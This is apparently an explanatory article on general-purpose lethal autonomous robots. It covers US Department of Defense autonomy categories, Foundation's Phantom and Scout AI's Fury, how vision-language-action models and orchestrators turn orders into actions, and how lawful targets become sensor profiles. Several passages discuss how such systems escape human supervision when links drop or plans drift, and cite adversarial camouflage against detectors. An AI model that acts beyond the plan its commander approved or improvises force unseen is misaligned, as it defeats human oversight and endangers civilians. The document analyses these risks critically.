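# General-purpose lethal autonomous robots and how to bound what they may do

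## What a general-purpose combat robot is, and why breadth matters

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons have existed for decades. Some ships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and some drones search for a radar transmitter and then dive into it. Almost all of these weapons do one job, and their design largely determines what they can hit.

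A general-purpose combat robot is a machine, or one control system used on many machines, that can operate several kinds of vehicles, weapons and equipment. The same robot might drive a truck, carry ammunition and guard a road with a rifle. Existing robots are a long way from this, though at least one company is openly building towards it. A general-purpose robot may well be able to do things that a narrow weapon's design prevents, and somebody then has to rule those things out through orders, software, added hardware, supervision or law.

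### The American categories

Most definitions used in public debate come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which sorts weapons by who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets on its own. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It does not need the operator's approval to engage, so it carries on if the operator looks away or loses the connection.

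The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The department includes a particular formation of enemy tanks in this term, but not a model of tank. Just Security's analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a hard case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human selected them.

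The hardware alone also doesn't show whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, says its Altius drone can run a whole mission under light supervision. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve or abort each engagement. The drone could act as an autonomous weapon, but people had chosen to run it as a semi-autonomous one and could change that choice.

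Other countries need not accept these definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the American text. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

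### One body, or one control system

A combat robot can be general in two ways, and they call for different limits.

One way is to build a single body that uses equipment made for people. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?*, Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine and co-founder of the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, argues that armies have designed their vehicles, tools and weapons around the human shape, so a human-shaped robot could climb into a Humvee, pick up an M4 rifle or stand behind a heavy machine gun. LeBlanc is describing the future, and he has a commercial interest in it. The company's chief executive said in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* that around ten robots had been deployed so far. Those in pilot programmes in Ukraine moved objects around. But LeBlanc's reasoning is sound, because a machine that can use a soldier's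 equipment needs no special version of each weapon, and no engineer has to decide in advance which weapons it will use.

The other way is to run many bodies from one control system. Each body may be quite narrow, such as a small drone with one warhead or a tracked vehicle with one gun, but the software controlling them has the combined capabilities of the whole set. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that such software should count as an autonomous weapon system if it selects and engages targets. The American definition already depends on that function, but officials still tend to apply it to the drone or munition that carries out the strike.

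This seems right, because if a program picks the target and sends a drone to strike it, the important choice happened before the drone did anything. But CSIS goes further and would include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a route planner or a tool that summarises intelligence reports, and rules written for weapons would fit those badly. The narrower test of whether the software selects and engages targets is enough to cover a control system connected to armed robots.

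One product can also combine the two forms. Robot makers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output movement commands. A developer could train one such model to run a humanoid, a vehicle and a gun turret. Taking away the humanoid's rifle would then limit the humanoid but not the turret, and a fault in the model could affect all three machines at once.

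### What a ship's gun cannot do

The Phalanx, which American warships have carried since 1980, shows how much work a narrow design does. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021)

 fact file lists a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, then checks whether it has destroyed them. No other close-in gun in service, according to the U.S. Navy, performs that whole sequence by itself. By the American definition it is plainly capable of acting as an autonomous weapon, and few people lose sleep over it.

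Much of the reason is physical. The gun weighs about six tonnes and stays on the ship. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of fire at 4,500 rounds a minute. Its target profile (the set of sensor readings it treats as a target) is also narrow. In its original role, it looks for radar contacts that approach the ship within a certain range of speeds, and a person walking along a quay does not produce such a reading. The Israeli Harpy drone, which Just Security calls arguably autonomous and dates to the early 1990s, has a similar limit because it attacks things that emit radar signals. It could perhaps mistake an airport's radar for a military one, but a person emits no radar signal for it to attack.

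Narrow weapons can still hit the wrong target. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, running in automatic mode, locked on to a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. But the error was limited to a few seconds of fire within a few miles of the ship, and the gun could not travel in search of another target.

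American policy relies on this narrowness. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack and engage only equipment, not people. A general-purpose robot on patrol would meet none of those conditions by design.

The table sets the gun's built-in limits beside what happens to each in a robot that can change vehicle, weapon and task.

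| Limit on the ship's gun | What becomes of it in a general-purpose robot |
|---|---|
| It stays on the ship | The robot walks, and a vehicle extends its reach to wherever the fuel lasts |
| Its original radar role covers fast, approaching objects | Cameras register almost everything, people included, and software has to sort them |
| It fires one calibre from one magazine | The robot can reload, or pick up a different weapon |
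| It only shoots | The robot can also drive, lift, block, break and carry |
| A new kind of target takes new equipment | A new task may take only new training or a software update |

The last row may matter most in the long run. An added optical sensor let the Phalanx engage small boats, helicopters and drones. That version first went to sea in 1999, 19 years after the original, and anyone inspecting the mount could see the new part. Foundation, by contrast, claims that its newest control system can learn a physical task from as few as 60 demonstrations, according to RBC-Ukraine's November 2026 report *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2*. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, the robot could learn new tasks after leaving the factory without any visible change on the outside.

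A robot is still limited by its battery, the wear on its joints and how much it can lift, but these limits are poor safeguards because its makers are trying to remove them. Foundation's first model carried 40 kilograms, and the company says its second carries 91.

Breadth also makes it harder to say when a machine becomes a weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not initially cover a humanoid that an army buys to load trucks, even though the robot may also be able to lift a rifle. The exemption ends once the robot is armed, but by then the army may have designed, tested and bought it as a porter. The Department of Defense also expects the AI in its weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses", but the selling point of a general-purpose robot is that its uses are open-ended.

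### The law that the limits have to serve

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, rests on three principles that matter here, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives their standard wording. Distinction means that an attacker may direct force only at military objectives and people who are fighting, never at civilians or civilian objects. A related rule bans attacking anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack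 if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive.

These duties fall on people. Under American policy, too, those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. With a narrow weapon, a commander can make much of the judgement before switching it on, because its effects are known. Breadth undermines this advance judgement. If a commander approves a rifle for use beside a row of houses and the robot switches to a heavy machine gun during the night, the commander's judgement no longer covers what the robot is doing.

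### A robot at a road junction

In a hypothetical example, an army unit leaves a two-legged robot armed with a rifle to guard a road junction for 12 hours. The robot can also drive, and there is a truck within its reach. A supervisor monitors the robot by radio, but the link drops out without warning, sometimes for a few seconds and sometimes for much longer. Enemy fighters may try to pass through the junction, and civilians also use the road.

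While the link works, the unit could have the supervisor select each target, which makes the robot semi-autonomous, or let the robot select targets while the supervisor can stop it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the link fails, a robot that needs the supervisor to select targets cannot fire at a new one, and the junction may fall. A robot that selects its own targets can continue, but without supervision. The same robot with the same rifle can therefore change category several times in a shift.

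Giving the robot all its targets at the start does not help much. "Enemy fighters who approach the junction" describes a general class of people, most of whom nobody has yet seen, and under the American definition that is not a specific target group. Such a broad order would make the robot autonomous even with a perfect radio. Conditions may also change after the order is given, since the road may be empty at midnight and full of families at dawn. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator, and at the junction it can get that input only by radio.

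The robot might park the truck across the road as a barrier, which could be a sensible and bloodless way to do the job. It might also block an ambulance with the truck, chase a car beyond the area the unit meant it to guard, or hit someone in the dark. None of this requires the rifle, and rules about selecting targets barely cover most of it.

### Where a limit can go

A limit that stopped the robot from ever firing would be simple to build, and no army would accept it as the general answer. The Department of Defense states outright that minimising failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The limits therefore have to let some uses of force through and stop others. There are seven places to put them:

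- The order. A commander can tell the robot to stay at the junction and leave the truck alone, and can add rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. Orders are cheap and can change by the hour, but they work only if the software interprets the words as the commander meant them.
- The model. Developers can train the neural network to refuse certain acts, such as shooting at someone who has surrendered. That training goes wherever the model goes, into every body it runs. It makes a refusal likely without guaranteeing one.
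- The action filter. A safety filter is separate software that checks each proposed action and passes, changes or blocks it. It can enforce a geofence, a boundary on a map that the machine may not cross or fire beyond. It cannot enforce a rule about surrender unless something upstream can recognise surrender.
- The hardware. The unit can take the truck's keys, hand over a single magazine, or fit an interlock, a device that prevents the rifle from firing until set conditions are met. Such measures can hold when the software is wrong. A magazine cannot tell a fighter from a farmer, though.
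- The supervisor. A person can judge an odd situation that nobody wrote a rule for, provided that the radio works and there is time to look.
- The approval process. Before the robot reaches any junction, officials can decide which weapons and tasks it may have, and lawyers can carry out a weapon review, a state's legal examination of whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. Both are easier when the machine has one purpose.
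- The treaty. States can agree to ban some uses and restrict others, which is the only one of the seven that also reaches the army on the other side of the junction. They would first have to agree on what they are restricting, and then find a way to check a limit that may exist only in software.

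## The robots and control software that exist in 2026

No army has a machine like the robot at the junction. The closest things to it in 2026 are two products from Californian start-ups. Foundation Future Industries, in San Francisco, makes Phantom, a humanoid robot intended to use equipment designed for people. Scout AI makes Fury, a single control program intended to run many kinds of robot. Most public information about either product comes from the company selling it.

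### Phantom in Ukraine

In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes a machine about 175 centimetres tall, with eight cameras, five-fingered hands and a walking speed of 1.7 metres a second, roughly a brisk human walk. The two robots did only support work, which according to RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* mostly meant carrying ammunition and food to positions under fire. Foundation's managers judged the trial a success, according to the same article, but that is hard to assess without a count of completed trips and falls.

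The MK-1's faults are better established, because the company had no reason to invent them. By most accounts it could carry only about 20 kilograms, too little for serious resupply. It had no proper protection against water, and its battery ran down too soon for long operations. RBC-Ukraine reported in November that the tests also showed that a field robot needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall. Foundation says its new MK2 fixes some of these faults, and plans early production for the start of 2027.

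Phantom's ability to use weapons is much less clear. bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, which relays an article in TIME, reports that it can use pistols, shotguns and M-16-type rifles. But the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, later said that weapons tests might begin in 2027, according to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*. Phantom's use of rifles is therefore best treated as a design goal.

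The Next Web reported earlier in 2026 that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict, and that still appears to be true in early December. Foundation's defence work was still focused on logistics in November, but the company has not ruled out armed versions if the American military asks for them. It says a person must make the final decision on whether to use force.

The $24 million in research contracts widely credited to Foundation does not show that the US armed forces compared Phantom with its rivals and chose it. The contracts came from the Army, Navy and Air Force, for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. UA.News' *Foundation failed to pay salaries, CEO borrowed $4.6 million from company*, relaying CNBC, says that Boardwalk Robotics held them, and Foundation bought Boardwalk in late 2024. Foundation also says it is discussing the sale of up to 1,000 robots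 to Israel for use in tunnels under Gaza, but IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* reports no purchase agreement. At about $150,000 each, 1,000 robots would cost about $150 million, roughly six times the value of the research contracts.

Foundation may not be able to build the 50,000 robots it was targeting by the end of 2027. It missed its payroll on 30 October. Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, is considering a $150 million investment, which had not closed by late November (Faisal, *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline*, 2026). Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder who made many of the public claims about Phantom, is suing the company for wrongful termination and unpaid wages (Focal News, *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages*, 2026).

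Military interest in humanoids goes beyond one company. The US Army's xTechHumanoid competition received 103 proposals and tested finalists at a Marine base in Virginia in September. Its example tasks included clearing obstacles, fighting fires and checkpoint security, which is close to the job at the junction. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Robert Griffin, a researcher at IHMC Robotics, one of the five winners, said each individual requirement was beyond the state of the art. He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours. Griffin's company had just won, so he had little to gain from understating what the robots could do.

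### Fury in California

Scout AI demonstrated its Fury software in February 2026 by destroying a truck. A commander typed an objective, then approved the plan Fury produced. A ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released drones, one of which found the truck, flew into it and detonated. Scout AI (2026) says the machines were real, with no script and nobody driving them by hand.

The company also says that a human stayed "in the loop for supervision", but Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. Whether the strike was autonomous under the American definition depends on whether the commander chose that particular truck or only described a kind of vehicle to look for.

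The demonstration shows only that one program can direct a vehicle and several drones through a complete strike on an unarmed truck. A failure rate can't be estimated from a single filmed success, and a test range has no enemy trying to deceive the cameras and no civilians on the road. Scout AI advertises Fury for land, air, sea and space, but the demonstration covered only land and air.

Scout AI has less of a problem with money than Foundation. It announced a $100 million investment round in April and said it had booked $11 million in defence contracts in its first year (Scout AI, 2026). It had 34 employees at the time. When it showed the strike, the company held four contracts with the US Department of Defense and was competing for another on controlling groups of drones. It thought then that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment.

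### Other programmes

Shield AI, a larger American company, makes Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a human pilot. The Next Web reports that Hivemind has been tested in combat conditions and that Shield AI recently raised $2 billion to expand it. Hivemind works across different aircraft, but it only has to fly them and doesn't have to handle other tasks, such as driving a truck or opening a door.

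Robots that use unmodified human vehicles existed before Phantom. In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory flew ROBOpilot, a frame of actuators, cameras and a robotic arm that replaces the pilot's seat in a small Cessna and works the ordinary controls. KAIST, a South Korean university, built Pibot, a humanoid that sits in the pilot's seat and uses a language model to draw on flight manuals, and has tested it in a flight simulator. Russia's humanoid FEDOR fired pistols at targets in a video that a Russian official published in 2017, and it travelled to the International Space Station two years later. Machines can evidently operate equipment made for people, at least under controlled conditions, but none of these three has shown that it can switch between vehicles, weapons and ordinary tasks as a soldier does.

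Chinese programmes are harder to assess. The Next Web describes a humanoid that China showed at an event for military cadets in Nanjing, but a person's movements controlled the robot, so the display is poor evidence of autonomy. WuBa Intelligent Tech, backed by the state arms company NORINCO, has secured about $69 million for its four-legged RoboWolf machines. The broadcaster France 24 found that viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were AI-generated.

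Russia has focused on simpler machines, including Kurier, a ground vehicle with a mortar that loads and fires without human input. It is unclear from that description who chooses the target. The ground robots in regular use on both sides of the war in Ukraine have wheels, tracks or four legs.

### How an order becomes a movement

Older autonomous machines mostly follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as "if the path is blocked, turn left." New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes Fury as a replacement for such rules, built on a family of vision-language-action models, which learn from examples.

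Designs differ, and neither company has publicly described its own in full, but they usually follow a similar sequence. Suppose the unit at the junction tells its robot to fetch the ammunition box from the truck.

1. The robot collects the order, the latest camera images and readings from its joints. Mud on a lens or a misheard word affects everything that follows.
2. The network cuts each image into small patches and turns every patch, and every piece of the order, into a list of numbers. A distant or half-hidden object may leave little trace in them.
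3. The network relates these numbers to each other, so that "ammunition box" becomes linked to the part of the image with the box in it. The link may instead fall on a toolbox of the same colour. Many models do not have to name the object they have picked before the arm moves, so nobody gets a warning.
4. The network outputs a short movement. RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, divides the range of each hand movement into 256 steps and picks one, much as a language model picks its next word. If the hand can move ten centimetres either way, each step is just under a millimetre. Other models produce a short burst of continuous motion. An unfamiliar order usually produces some movement too, and it may be the wrong one.
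5. A faster controller turns the movement into commands for the motors and keeps the robot balanced. The box may be heavier than expected, or a worn joint may slip.
6. The cameras take new images and the cycle repeats until the job is done. Small errors can build up here. If the hand drifts a few centimetres, the camera view may no longer resemble anything in the training examples, which makes the next movement less reliable.

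Training explains why the errors take this form. In the basic method, people demonstrate a task many times, and developers adjust the network to make the demonstrated movements more likely. They do this by raising $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$, the probability that a network with settings $\theta$ gives to the demonstrator's action $a$, given the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. The demonstrator's reason for the action is not part of this calculation. A network trained on soldiers who lower their rifles when someone surrenders might learn to respond to surrender, or it might learn to respond to raised arms. If it learned to respond only to raised arms, it could fail to recognize the surrender of a wounded fighter who cannot raise his.

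Foundation also describes its software as a world model, which predicts how objects will move over time. A robot with a good world model could compare several movements before making one, but if the predictions are wrong, it may choose the worst of them.

### How one order becomes several

An orchestrator, one level above this, is a model that divides an order among machines and adjusts the division as reports come back. In Scout AI's demonstration, according to Jacobs, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) did the planning and delegated to models of around 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent their own commands to the software that controls driving and flight.

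The table shows how an order passes through those stages, based on Scout AI's description of Fury. The errors are hypothetical examples, and no one has reported them in Fury.

| Stage | What the system does | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turns the commander's sentence into a sequence of tasks | "Clear the road" could mean towing wrecks away or attacking vehicles |
| Approval | Shows the plan to the commander, who accepts it | The plan leaves out the houses beside the target |
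| Tasking | Gives each machine its part in plain language | The condition "only if the road is empty" drops out of the shorter order |
| Translation | Reads a machine's documentation and writes commands in the format it accepts | The command has the right format but the wrong coordinates |
| Execution | Lets the model on each machine drive or fly | Any of the errors in the previous list |
| Monitoring | Combines video and position reports, then changes the tasks | One drone misidentifies a truck, and the others converge on it |
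| Damage assessment | Reports whether the strike worked | Smoke hides an intact target, or a wreck looks intact and draws a second strike |

Small error rates compound over a sequence like this. If an order has to pass through ten steps, each step works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole order succeeds about 60% of the time. Real systems can do better by noticing a mistake and trying again, which is one reason to use an orchestrator, but trying again doesn't help after a drone has exploded.

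Drones running copies of one model may also fail together. If two of them observe the same truck, they may well make the same mistake about what it is, whereas two soldiers might disagree. The orchestrator could then treat the drones' agreement as confirmation.

Scout AI says Fury adjusts its plan as the situation changes and keeps the machines within limits on timing, priorities and authority. Unless large changes go back to the commander for approval, the machines may end up carrying out a plan very different from the one the commander approved. Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who supports using AI in defence, told Wired that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Separate software that checks commands before they take effect could catch some of these errors, particularly a coordinate outside the permitted area.

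### Why armies want breadth

The most obvious reason to use these robots is to keep soldiers out of danger. Foundation's managers say the Ukrainian trial showed that a humanoid can take over some of the deadliest supply runs. The company is also preparing tests with the US Marine Corps in which Phantom would place explosives on doors so that Marines don't have to. Robots can also work where radiation, chemicals or biological agents would harm a person.

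Much of that benefit doesn't require a general-purpose machine. Newsbomb's *Η Ουκρανία αναπτύσσει τα πρώτα πολεμικά ρομπότ στην ιστορία*, citing the state outlet United24, reports that Ukraine carried out 7,495 robotic operations in January 2026. Most of them delivered ammunition, weapons and supplies, which a tracked cart can do. A humanoid would be more useful only where a cart has to stop, such as at a staircase, a closed door or the entrance to a low bunker.

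LeBlanc's reason for a human shape, that the robot can use existing equipment, is a better argument for building a robot that can do many jobs. Such a robot could also change jobs during a campaign, hauling supplies one week and guarding a depot the next. A control system such as Fury also makes use of existing equipment. It sends each drone or vehicle commands in the format its software already accepts, so the army can keep its mixed fleet and one person can direct several machines at once.

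Jamming makes robots with a capable onboard model more appealing. An enemy can stop a remote-controlled robot by blocking its radio, but a robot with such a model can continue. A broad model has an advantage over a script because it may be able to find another route or use a different tool without contacting an operator. For the unit at the junction, this is the main reason both to buy such a robot and to worry about it, since it is freest to improvise when nobody can see what it is doing.

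### What stands in the way

Power supply strictly limits what any walking robot can do. Phantom's new model has a 3-kilowatt-hour battery. Over the 12-hour shift at the junction, that allows an average of 250 watts for the motors, cameras and computers together. That might be enough for the robot to stand and watch, but probably not to walk for much of the night. A vehicle can carry a larger battery or a generator.

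A humanoid is less reliable than a cart because it has more parts that can break. About 20 motors move Phantom, and according to bzh.life, even a small fault can disable one of them. If a motor fails, a humanoid may fall on its rifle, while a cart would stay upright. Mud, dust and rain make faults more likely.

Hands are another difficulty, because pulling the trigger is the easy part of using a gun. A soldier also changes magazines, clears stoppages and finds the safety catch by touch, often in gloves and in the dark. Foundation claims that its software can learn a single physical operation from 60 demonstrations, but that figure doesn't show how often the robot then performs it correctly.

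Foundation charges about $150,000 for an MK-1, or $100,000 a year to lease one, and hopes to bring the cost below $20,000 if it ever makes 500,000 robots. Ground robots without legs are already in serial production. ARX Robotics, a European firm, is scaling up to 1,800 vehicles a year at a British plant. An army can afford to lose cheap machines, but losing a general-purpose robot may also give the enemy a copy of the software that runs all the others.

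Fury avoids many of these obstacles because it needs no legs or hands and uses drones and vehicles that armies can already buy. If Scout AI's estimate of at least a year holds, Fury could be ready to deploy sometime in 2027, when Phantom's first weapons tests might only be starting. The first general-purpose combat robot in service may therefore be a program controlling several ordinary machines.

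## Turning a lawful target into something sensors can test

Before a robot can select its own targets, someone has to write its target profile. The law defines a lawful target largely by its part in the fighting, which cameras and microphones cannot measure directly. The profile therefore has to use measurable features that lawful targets usually have and other people and objects rarely do.

Landmines are the simplest example of the problem. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, describes a common anti-personnel mine whose entire target profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms. The designer intended it for enemy soldiers, but children and farm animals also weigh more than that. An anti-vehicle mine that requires 150 kilograms won't go off under most people on foot, but it will go off under a tractor as well as a tank.

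### What each step loses

An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Turning these conditions into a profile that sensors can test takes four steps.

1. Lawyers and commanders choose a class of objects that normally meets both conditions, such as enemy tanks. This discards the circumstances, so the class still includes a tank that its crew abandoned last month.
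2. Engineers choose features that sensors can measure and that members of the class share, such as outline, engine heat or sound. This discards everything the sensors can't register, including who is inside.
3. Somebody decides how close a match has to be. A strict setting misses real targets, and a loose one admits other things.
4. The machine compares its sensor readings with the profile, perhaps hours later and in different weather. It ignores any change that the profile doesn't cover.

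A neural network changes the second step because it learns its own features from the training images. Article 36 warns that the things such a network mistakes for a target may not look like one to a person. A commander would then struggle to predict what else in the area might trigger the weapon.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack. People can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but an autonomous weapon still has to identify the object in front of its sensor as a launcher and not a lorry.

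Lawyers disagree about how much commanders must verify before activating a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), holds that commanders must satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike across the whole area and period of use will be lawful. Sari replies that commanders cannot finish verifying a target before it has been found. On either view, a target profile is safer when the legal status of the targets it covers is unlikely to change after launch.

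### From a radar to a truck

The radar-hunting Harpy drone is close to the ideal case, because the signal it measures comes from the same activity that makes the radar a military objective. According to Sari, it compares any signal it picks up in its assigned area with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and it breaks off an attack if the radar switches off. But the library holds no information about what surrounds the radar, such as a block of flats next door.

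A tank doesn't have to broadcast a signal, so a weapon has to recognise it by appearance. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike. The learned features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. If a network relied on tracks and a long barrel, for instance, it might mistake an excavator with its arm out for a tank.

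Tanks are fairly easy to classify legally. The ICRC counts them, along with armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships, as military objectives by nature, meaning that their contribution to the fighting varies little with context. Trucks are much harder, because a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. An identical truck may be full of fleeing families. A sharper camera would help tell a tank from an excavator, but it can't distinguish two identical trucks whose cargo is out of sight.

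### What a sensor can establish about a person

A person's legal status depends on their membership of a force, conduct and physical condition, and it can change within seconds. Each obvious cue captures only part of this.

A camera can match the pattern of a uniform at close range in decent light. A match is reasonable evidence that the wearer belongs to an army, but the law protects some people in uniform, including military medics, chaplains, and soldiers who have surrendered or lost consciousness. Civilians also buy surplus camouflage, and many fighters in armed groups wear ordinary clothes.

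Carrying a weapon is an unreliable sign that someone is a lawful target. Software can often detect a rifle-shaped object, but a broom or a length of pipe may have much the same outline from 200 metres. Even if the object is a rifle, the person carrying it may be a police officer, shopkeeper or herder who has it for protection. Software can just as easily miss a fighter who leaves his rifle under a blanket until he needs it.

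Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, but sensors may not be able to detect whether they are doing so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for himself, but he is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy, and a camera would record the same thing in both cases.

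*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds a similar problem in cyber operations. In one scenario, a civilian deliberately directs an autonomous system against a military target, but none of the observable measures distinguishes this from indirect work such as scientific research or weapons production. Cyber operations leave different traces from a man at a roadside, but in both cases the missing facts are purpose and causal connection.

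When those facts are missing, a profile's author may be tempted to use cruder substitutes, such as age and sex. Article 36 recalls the suggestion that American assessments of drone strikes assumed men of military age to be combatants. According to Sari, the US Department of Defense's legal manual now treats being a military-aged male as insufficient grounds for attack on its own. A neural network could still learn to use age and sex as cues if most of the fighters in its training images were young men, even if nobody programmed it to.

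Surrender has no single agreed sign. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may also move much like one about to raise it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) nevertheless rates the recognition of protected symbols and basic signs of surrender as anywhere from easy to difficult, but not impossible. In its demonstration, a standard detector finds the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital. But a red cross is a fixed symbol painted to be noticed, so detecting one is little evidence that a system could recognize a frightened person's gestures of surrender.

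Wounds are even harder to test for. A thermal camera can show that a body on the ground is warm, but not whether the person is unconscious, asleep, hiding or lining up a shot. Some wounded people lie still, and others wave their arms in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help, which could look like an attack.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons should carry sensors and software to recognise wounded, surrendering and unarmed people, so that protection no longer depends on wearing a symbol. Such recognition would be a useful extra reason for a robot to hold fire, but relying on it as the main safeguard would be dangerous. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a robot that shoots unless it detects a sign of protection reverses that presumption. The advocacy group Article 36 makes this objection to all "do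 not attack" profiles, because they shift the burden onto civilians to make themselves recognisable. If a surrender detector worked nine times out of ten, the robot could still shoot one in ten of the people giving themselves up.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when fighters are rare. Suppose 10,000 people pass the junction during the robot's 12-hour shift, and 20 of them are fighters. The software flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

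It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also flags 1% of the other 9,980 people, which is about 100. The share of flags that are right is therefore

$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 9{,}980} \approx \frac{19}{119} \approx 16\%.$$

The robot raises a flag about every six minutes, and roughly five out of six flags are on someone who isn't a fighter. The 1% error rate measures how often the robot flags innocent passers-by, not how many of the people it flags, and might shoot, are innocent.

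States require different levels of certainty for an attack. Sari reports that Norway requires a target to be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain, he reports, gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, and the United States requires an honest belief in good faith, which rules out speculation. If the robot has no other evidence, a flag that is right 16% of the time fails even Norway's test. To reach 50%, the software would have to cut its wrong flags from one passer-by in 100 to about one in 525 while still flagging 19 fighters.

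The result depends heavily on who is present and on whether a second check makes the same mistakes:

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.1% of other people | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| A second check with the same error rates, fully independent | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| A second check that repeats half of the wrong flags | 18 | 50 | 27% |
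| The same software with only 80 other people present | 19 | 1 | 96% |

A second image from the same camera is unlikely to be independent of the first, because a farmer's hoe that resembles a rifle in one image will probably resemble a rifle in the next. A different kind of evidence, such as the sound of a shot from the same spot, would help much more.

The last row of the table shows why the ICRC stresses keeping civilians out of the area. Clearing civilians from the road raises the share of correct flags from 16% to 96% without any change to the software. An army that tests its robot on a range full of role-playing fighters would get a similarly high share, but would learn little about how the robot would perform in a crowded market.

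### How well recognition works in practice

The 95% and 1% above are assumptions, and there don't seem to be good published figures to replace them. A useful study would test a system at one fixed setting on fighters among civilians, and count both the fighters it misses and the civilians it mistakes for fighters, but most published work measures something easier.

Detectors are usually scored by average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, across all settings from strict to loose. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier research on bad weather for reporting such averages when a deployed system has to run at one setting. A detector with a high average could produce far too many false alarms at the setting an army chooses.

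*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports how well YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, found an unaltered vehicle under different conditions. Its average precision was about 92 out of 100 both at noon and at night, but 79 in what was apparently the fog test. Newer detectors may well do better, but the drop came from the weather alone, and finding a vehicle is simpler than deciding whose it is.

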